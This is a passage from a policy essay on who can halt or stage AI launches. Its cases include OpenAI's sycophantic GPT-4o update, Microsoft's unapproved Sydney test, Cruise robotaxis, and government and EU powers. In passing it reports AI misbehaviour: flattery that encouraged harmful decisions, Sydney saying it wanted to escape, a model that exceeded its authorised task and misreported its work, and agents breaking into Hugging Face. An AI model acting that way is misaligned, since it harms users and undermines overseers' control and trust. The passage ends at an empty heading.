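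Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find ways around Fable's safeguards. It objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a limited bypass, shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. But Anthropic didn't specify, in its June statement or its account of the model's return, what result would have led it to suspend the model itself. It has since started drafting a scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Bypasses would be scored on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. To use the scale as a stop condition, Anthropic would have to specify the score at which the model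 goes offline.

The suspension disrupted customers, whether or not it was justified. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warns businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because access and safeguards had changed. Businesses that used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also waited longer to regain access than Anthropic's direct customers did.

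### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the option to choose older models, though not as a safety measure. Many users objected immediately. In a Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". About 10,000 people upvoted the post.

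Sam Altman announced on Sunday 10 August that GPT-4o would return for paying customers. According to VentureBeat, it was back as a default option for all of them by the following Wednesday, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any later removal. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even if GPT-5 did better in most ways. He later said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

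OpenAI could reverse its removal of GPT-4o within days because it had suspended the model and kept the weights. It might also have avoided much of the distress by staging the removal. If it had first withdrawn GPT-4o from a random 1% of users, it would probably have heard the same objections from far fewer people, and could have told everyone else the removal date early enough for them to adjust.

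An urgent safety stop can't wait for that. Users would object just as strongly, but their distress isn't evidence that the model is safe to restore. Some of the qualities they miss may even be part of the problem, as with the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. Both the model and its sudden disappearance may harm someone who relies on it every night, so a developer needs to plan support for such people before it has to switch the model off.

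## Three launches whose checks did not hold back the release

Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI released three AI systems despite having reviewers or tests that could have delayed each release. Most of what is known about the first, Microsoft's test in India, comes from former OpenAI staff and directors, some of whom testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, the founder of a rival AI company. Anonymous employees described the rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024, and an OpenAI representative partly agreed. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake with GPT-4o in 2025.

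### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI's models could reach the public through its own products or Microsoft's. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, supplied its computers and planned to build its models into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies shared a Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release.

Microsoft (2023) described this board in a document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, which was meant to happen before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed records for the board of the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of the finished product.

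This was an ambitious arrangement for 2021, when no law required it. Microsoft explained what would start a review, but not what would make a model fail one or what would happen to a team that released a model without asking the board.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, with users in India. Digital Trends later reported that a post on Microsoft's support site, dated 23 November, mentioned "rude" replies from a bot called "Sidney". In February 2023 Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of users elsewhere. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). The test in India had produced a warning more than two months earlier.

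The question of approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, spoke to the New York Times (the NZ Herald reprinted the article). He said some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot in India contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval before the test. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

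Microsoft's statements about the test conflict. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes the earliest statement below. The latest comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

| Date | What Microsoft said |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | It began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models" |
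| October 2023 | The joint review process had covered several advanced models, including GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | The India tests used no OpenAI models; Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board approved it |
| By April 2026 | It had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India |

The February 2023 statement may be literally true, since Microsoft could have started with older models and switched to GPT-4 two years later. But the June 2024 denial was wrong, and it made Kokotajlo's warning easier to dismiss. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied his only specific complaint.

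Microsoft has confirmed which model it tested, but the evidence that it lacked approval still comes from OpenAI's side. That evidence is fairly strong because several people gave similar accounts. According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft deployed the model before the safety board had evaluated it. None of these accounts identifies who at Microsoft made the decision.

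OpenAI's directors seem to have found out about the breach in India by chance. According to The New Yorker, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, a director, whether she knew about "the breach" as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

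These accounts don't give the date when Altman learned of the test. The Madhyamam summary reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff. The criticism that Altman withheld news of the test in his briefings depends on whether he knew about it when he gave them.

Microsoft had a reasonable argument for testing with real users. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." But no public evidence shows that the complaints from India delayed the February release.

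OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange replies might take time, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). If reviewers did approve the early-2023 release, as Microsoft maintains, it matters whether they had seen the complaints from India. It's also unclear what the "predecessor" board was, since Microsoft had dated the joint board's procedures to 2021.

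The test in India probably did little direct harm. Campbell testified that the model posed no significant risk, according to AIChief's *Musk’s lawsuit puts OpenAI’s safety to the test*. She objected to the precedent because she wanted people to follow the safety process reliably before the technology became more powerful. She was right to object even if the model was harmless, because the review was supposed to determine whether it was harmless before anyone used it.

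A launch can also avoid review if someone decides that it doesn't need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Musk's side had an interest in making Altman look bad, so the lawyer's claim isn't proof. But the risk exists wherever the person who wants to launch also decides which launches the reviewers see.

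### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the testing procedure it had announced for catastrophic risks. The company's preparedness team would test the model, using human evaluators such as biologists with doctorates, and outside auditors, if the risks seemed high enough. The Safety Advisory Group would then receive a scorecard of the risks and advise OpenAI's leaders on whether anything needed to change.

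OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and three people told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The Post's article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reports that testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, also cites unnamed sources but gives the testing time as nine days. The two figures may count different work.

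OpenAI disputed part of this account. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said one week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". The critics and OpenAI could both be right, since a team can run every planned test and still have too little time to think about the results.

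The preparedness team had tried to make up for the short schedule. In the weeks before the launch, it rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

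The fallback plan was a good idea because it made refusal easier. A reviewer who wants to block a launch usually has to argue for cancelling the planned announcement, advertising and party. Under this plan, OpenAI could have rejected the newest version and still launched a product in May.

But the plan, as OpenAI described it, covered alarming results, not unclear ones. If a puzzling biology result turned up on the fifth day of a seven-day test and took three days to check, nobody could resolve it before the deadline. Under a safer rule, OpenAI would have launched the earlier version unless the new one had clearly passed. It would then have used this fallback whenever the testers ran out of time, even if nobody had shown that the new version was dangerous.

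The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which was under the same time pressure, that it would have limited time to analyse the results. An adviser who gets a scorecard shortly before a launch can check whether a number is above a threshold, but has little chance to question how the testers got it or to ask for another test. The group could also only advise OpenAI's leaders, who had chosen the launch date.

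OpenAI launched the new version in May. Many employees had expected it to pass, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that the company missed a catastrophic risk. But this is weak evidence that the review process was sound. If 19 of every 20 new models are safe, a review that approves everything will make the right decision 95% of the time, even though it never stops an unsafe model.

OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features for more safety work, according to Held, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company postponed the new voice functions until the autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that outside red teamers worked from early March to late June, so they started well before the final week and continued after the launch. Some of their later work may have concerned functions that weren't yet public.

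Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The following April, the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The cuts may reflect faster methods as well as lower standards, but the report gives no indication that OpenAI kept its promise.

In 2026, two employees emailed OpenAI executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. This exchange took place months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to a New York Times investigation published in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said it takes all such reports seriously, but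 recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered its users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also encouraged anger, impulsive actions and negative emotions. The report describes four main kinds of check before the launch:

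| Check | What OpenAI looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Skills such as maths and coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good results |
| Hands-on use by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
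| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. It also tested for problems such as deception and made-up facts, but mostly to track progress. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had already written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but it had no criterion for deciding whether a new version followed that rule.

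The A/B test was especially unlikely to find the problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had already changed the training to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained this way should get good ratings whether or not its advice is good, and a larger sample would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

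The expert testers gave the only warning. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". Georgetown Law asks in its brief who authorised the release and what score the update needed. OpenAI's account attributes the decision only to "we" and doesn't give a required score.

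The fault then took only a few days to become obvious:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 | OpenAI completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI completed the rollout before it had learned much from the first people to get the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the company had stopped at 1% for the weekend, up to five million of them would have got the faulty model, which would probably have been enough to produce many complaints. But OpenAI would have had to read those complaints and a sample of conversations to notice the problem, because the ratings it had used in the A/B test would have continued to look good.

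OpenAI's response after Sunday was much better. It changed the instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback. It still had the earlier version and restored it without waiting for a complete explanation.

Users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and had told someone they were a messenger from God. Georgetown Law's brief also describes much more serious cases, including the death of a man who had become romantically attached to the chatbot. The brief doesn't establish that the April update caused these cases, and AI models were sycophantic both before and after the update. OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

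OpenAI attributes the launch mainly to a gap in its tests, while the brief puts more weight on the company's commercial interest in pleasing users and on the departure of many safety researchers over the previous year. The lack of a sycophancy test supports OpenAI's explanation. But a company's priorities also determine which tests it builds, and OpenAI had measured much more carefully whether people liked the model than whether its answers were good for them.

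### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's report of 2 May 2025 promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process.
- It would improve its offline tests, its A/B tests and its checks on whether models follow the Model Spec.
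- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to try a model and give feedback before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

By the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them, according to Georgetown Law. The company had just promised to communicate better, and its abrupt removal of GPT-4o that August was a poor start, although this was a different kind of change from the April update.

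There is more evidence of progress on testing, because the simulation OpenAI's researchers described in 2026 addresses part of the gap the company identified after the April update.

OpenAI also appears to have acted on its promise to block launches over bad behaviour. When it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task. Prokerala's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that she had the same concern about how the model described its work to users. OpenAI had promised to block launches over deception, among other behaviours, and an agent that misreports its work can deceive its user.

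This is good evidence that a behavioural problem could stop a major launch in 2026. It's weaker evidence that sycophancy could stop a release, because an agent that exceeds its permissions can damage other people's computers, and a smaller update that flatters users might get less attention.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise about the alpha phase. Astra's "alpha testers" were chosen organisations, not ordinary users who had volunteered to report on the model's personality, so their work isn't evidence that it did.

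### Why one remedy wouldn't have fixed all three

All three launches lacked at least one of the requirements for a staged deployment, but they lacked them in different ways.

| Launch | Criteria written in advance | Measurement in real use | Someone able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2022 | Capability levels triggered a review, but Microsoft published no standard for passing | Users complained by November, with no known effect on the wider release | The safety board was supposed to review the model first, but Microsoft reportedly didn't wait for it |
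| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI had a risk scorecard, and an "alarming" result would trigger the fallback | The disputed tests all came before the launch | OpenAI's leaders could choose the earlier version, but their advisers had little time |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI had blocking criteria for some dangers but none for sycophancy | The A/B test measured approval; wider use revealed the fault within days | OpenAI's leaders could stop it, but the testers who noticed something wrong could not |

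The launch in India bypassed the safety board's review. A longer review or better tests would have made no difference if Microsoft launched before the board had finished. The companies needed a system that prevented a model from serving users without approval. OpenAI's Control Room now does something similar for research jobs, which need an approved safety case. Because two companies were involved, OpenAI would also have needed some penalty for a partner that released a model from its own computers without permission.

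The review of GPT-4o in 2024 took place, but its schedule left little time to refuse the release or request more tests. Giving the advisers a veto might not have helped, because they would have needed time to understand the results to use it responsibly. OpenAI could have fixed this by setting the launch date after the review, or by guaranteeing a minimum number of days between the last test and the decision. A company that can't move the date can still make the older version the default.

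More time probably wouldn't have fixed the April 2025 update, because OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy. The testers needed some power to require a response to their doubts. Under the telephone company's rule for qualitative warnings, the update would have waited until someone outside the product team had investigated and answered in writing. The earlier version of GPT-4o was working, so a few days' delay would have done OpenAI little harm.

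That rule might still have failed. The investigator could have looked into the testers' complaints about tone and missed the flattery. Expert testers may also feel that something is slightly off in most updates, and if so, giving each of them a veto would block nearly all updates. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, it's easy to overestimate how clear the warning looked before the launch. Requiring an answer to each warning is better than letting any tester stop a release, because a mistaken warning then leads only to a short investigation.

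These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders learned about the India test after complaints, a researcher's departure and a lawsuit. They learned about the 2024 tests because unhappy employees spoke to reporters, and about the 2025 update because users could see that the model had changed. If a company skips a review and nothing goes wrong, the public will probably never know. It will also seldom hear about a review that worked. For example, the joint safety board may have refused two of the three GPT-4 enhancements that Altman said it had approved, though it might only have postponed a decision.

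Nobody can use these launches to estimate how often such checks fail, or to conclude that OpenAI's are worse than its rivals'. Many former OpenAI employees have spoken publicly, and the company itself published the most useful account of the April 2025 failure. A developer that kept its staff quiet and explained nothing would have a cleaner public record. A fair comparison would require developers to report every launch that was due for review, including those that reviewers delayed, rejected or never saw.

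## Regulators and governments as the halting authority

In the three launches at Microsoft and OpenAI, the reviewers worked for the companies that wanted to launch. A government agency has no launch date to meet, and a developer's chief executive can't overrule it. But the agency doesn't keep the system's logs, so it usually has to base its decisions on evidence the developer has collected and chosen to hand over.

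### Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that wanted to charge passengers also needed permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise advanced through these steps over almost three years:

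| Date | What the agency allowed |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The DMV lets Cruise test cars with nobody at the wheel |
| September 2021 | The DMV grants a deployment permit for parts of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour |
| June 2022 | The commission lets Cruise charge for night-time rides in up to 30 driverless cars |
| August 2023 | The commission lets Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars |

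The last step removed several limits at once, over the city's objections. San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The city's transport agencies wanted the commission to expand the service in limited steps, each dependent on how well the cars had performed. The commission approved the full expansion by three votes to one. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour but conceded that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. California required companies to get approval before advancing to the next stage, but it set no criterion that the cars' safety record had to meet.

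A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

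The DMV took 22 days to stop Cruise's cars. The DMV says Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car made its initial stop. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The DMV spent about half of the 22 days finding out what had happened and half deciding what to do, and carrying out the stop took almost no time.

Cruise disputed that account and said it had shown the DMV the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it at three of them. Nobody at those meetings mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that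 staff had meant to deceive the officials. In a November 2024 agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted that a written report it had sent to the federal road-safety agency was false because it left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

The DMV could stop Cruise without its consent, and did so within weeks of the crash. But it relied on Cruise's account of the crash, and might have waited longer if another agency hadn't told it that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator with the power to halt a deployment needs at least one source of information that the company doesn't control.

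Better disclosure wouldn't have revealed this fault before the crash. Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, the company would have needed 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Limiting the number of cars doesn't make such a rare event easier to foresee, but it does make the event less likely to happen before someone finds the fault.

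California kept its separate permits after the crash, and in 2026 a robotaxi company still needs approval from both agencies. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV still hears from the company first, but leaving something out is riskier because the police know what they wrote. The DMV has also been rewriting its own rules, and a version it proposed in 2025 would let it restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or operating conditions. This would give it options between a request and a full suspension when it responds to a worrying incident.

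### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, had no comparable permits to apply for in June 2026. That month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners before anyone else. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

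OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly than Altman had, saying that it sent names and the government gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Without a published rule, nobody outside could tell whether the government was approving companies or only giving feedback. OpenAI also didn't name the approved organisations or say what kinds they were.

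No law required OpenAI to agree. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June directing agencies to set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The framework wasn't ready when OpenAI followed the request and launched the preview.

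OpenAI's cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, its best product, which gave OpenAI reason to take a government request seriously. *License To Model* (Mondaq, 2026) describes the government's approach as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of such controls. But *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the suspension, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

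On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after more meetings and testing by a centre within the Commerce Department. Reuters (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026) couldn't immediately verify this. OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the restricted preview began.

The government published no criterion for approving a customer or ending the preview. The model's cyber abilities fell short of Critical under OpenAI's criteria. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce one that worked. The government may have had good reasons for wanting more caution than OpenAI's framework required. But a 13-day preview with about 20 chosen companies couldn't provide much evidence about misuse by the public, so the testing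 was probably more informative.

The list of approved customers also did not affect the danger that followed. On 11 July, two days after the planned public launch, OpenAI's own agents were operating inside Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Government control limited to outside access does not cover a developer's in-house use of a model.

If the government tried to turn such requests into orders, it might also face a constitutional challenge. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes how a student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged rules in the 1990s that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that code was speech, and an appeal panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing was never completed, so there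 was no final appellate ruling. The free-speech argument seems stronger for published weights than for a hosted service.

### What the European Commission can order

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, among other duties. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Under the Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

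The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a suspected danger. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

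This power to examine the model would have helped in a case like Cruise's, because the AI Office doesn't have to accept the developer's account of what its system did. But developers don't need the Office's approval before launching a model, and the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of systemic risk. Before it acts, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who also has a right to be heard. These steps protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they will probably make a contested withdrawal take months. The powers also apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market, so they offer little control over a model used only by the developer's staff in California.

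As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have publicly restricted or withdrawn a model under these powers. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't, and it could have obtained changes through private discussions.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The states have filled some of the gap. Illinois passed S.B. 315, the first state law to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble existing company practices have become law.

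An audit gives outsiders a source of information, which the DMV lacked after the Cruise crash. But an annual audit can come too late to serve as a gate. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 by September, so an annual audit could miss the entire time a model is the company's newest. Auditors would also need a way to report a bad finding to someone who can act on it, without waiting for the next report.

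On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still help an employee who wants to show an auditor something, because the chief executive has publicly agreed to have one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

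### Anthropic's proposals for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk, including his own company's. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which a regulator must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed that qualified third parties test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

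OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. In terms of the four powers, OpenAI proposed an outside evaluator that can advise but not block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed an outside veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's answer to this question "sharply different".

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. An agency could act on any of four violations:

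- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The independent evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

A rule against the third violation would have been useful in May 2024, when OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week. It would let regulators act on a rushed evaluation even if the tests had revealed no problems. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

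Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency. It might have to sue, though it could impose a temporary measure if a catastrophe was imminent. It might also be barred from acting on its own judgement of the risk. The second limit would prevent an official from blocking a model out of political spite, but it would also mean the agency could not act if the evaluator had wrongly called a model safe.

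A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. According to Report's *В США начали продвигать законопроект о блокировке ИИ* (2026), which relays a Politico article, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to freeze a model, but only after experts registered with the department showed that the model could cause $1 billion in damage or a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, loss of control or a cyberattack.

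This threshold is far below the thousands of deaths at which OpenAI's framework calls harm severe, but proving the danger before it happens is hard. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, probably wouldn't have been enough unless experts could show that the same agents might do much worse. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the draft sets "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model and would override significant parts of state law. The second claim is awkward for Anthropic, whose June framework said Congress shouldn't override state laws without a rigorous federal regime.

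*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, with mandatory testing done by government agencies or licensed third parties. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one, compared with 14 days in Anthropic's own trial. The government could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Amodei also now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

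Blocking internal use would address the kind of danger that the staggered release of GPT-5.6 did not. It would also require far more inspection, because outsiders can't see a new internal model the way they can see a new product. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every such company, as Anthropic has begun to do. The evaluators would have to be able to report to the government, which would otherwise again depend on what the company told it.

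Congress may consider several versions of these ideas in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI systems more capable than humans at most intellectual tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also create a federal department whose approval developers would need before deploying other advanced models. Democrats will control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

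### How the authorities compare

| Authority | What it can see | How fast it can act | Whether its criteria are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's DMV | Company reports, and what police and other agencies pass on | 22 days after the Cruise crash | Grounds for suspension, yes; it had no published safety score for expanding a service |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | What developers and other companies tell it, and its own tests | Within hours, in the case of Fable 5 | No |
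| White House, by request | A preview of the model, and government tests | Before launch, if the developer agrees | No |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Probably months if the developer objects | Duties and powers, yes; no pass mark |
| The agency in Anthropic's June framework | The developer's reports and an independent evaluation | As fast as a court allows, or sooner in an emergency | The four violations, yes; "significant risk" remains undefined |

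The fastest authority in the table published the least about its criteria, but a government can act quickly without secrecy. It could publish the grounds for an emergency stop and the date the stop expires, then explain its evidence to a judge within days.

### Objections and replies

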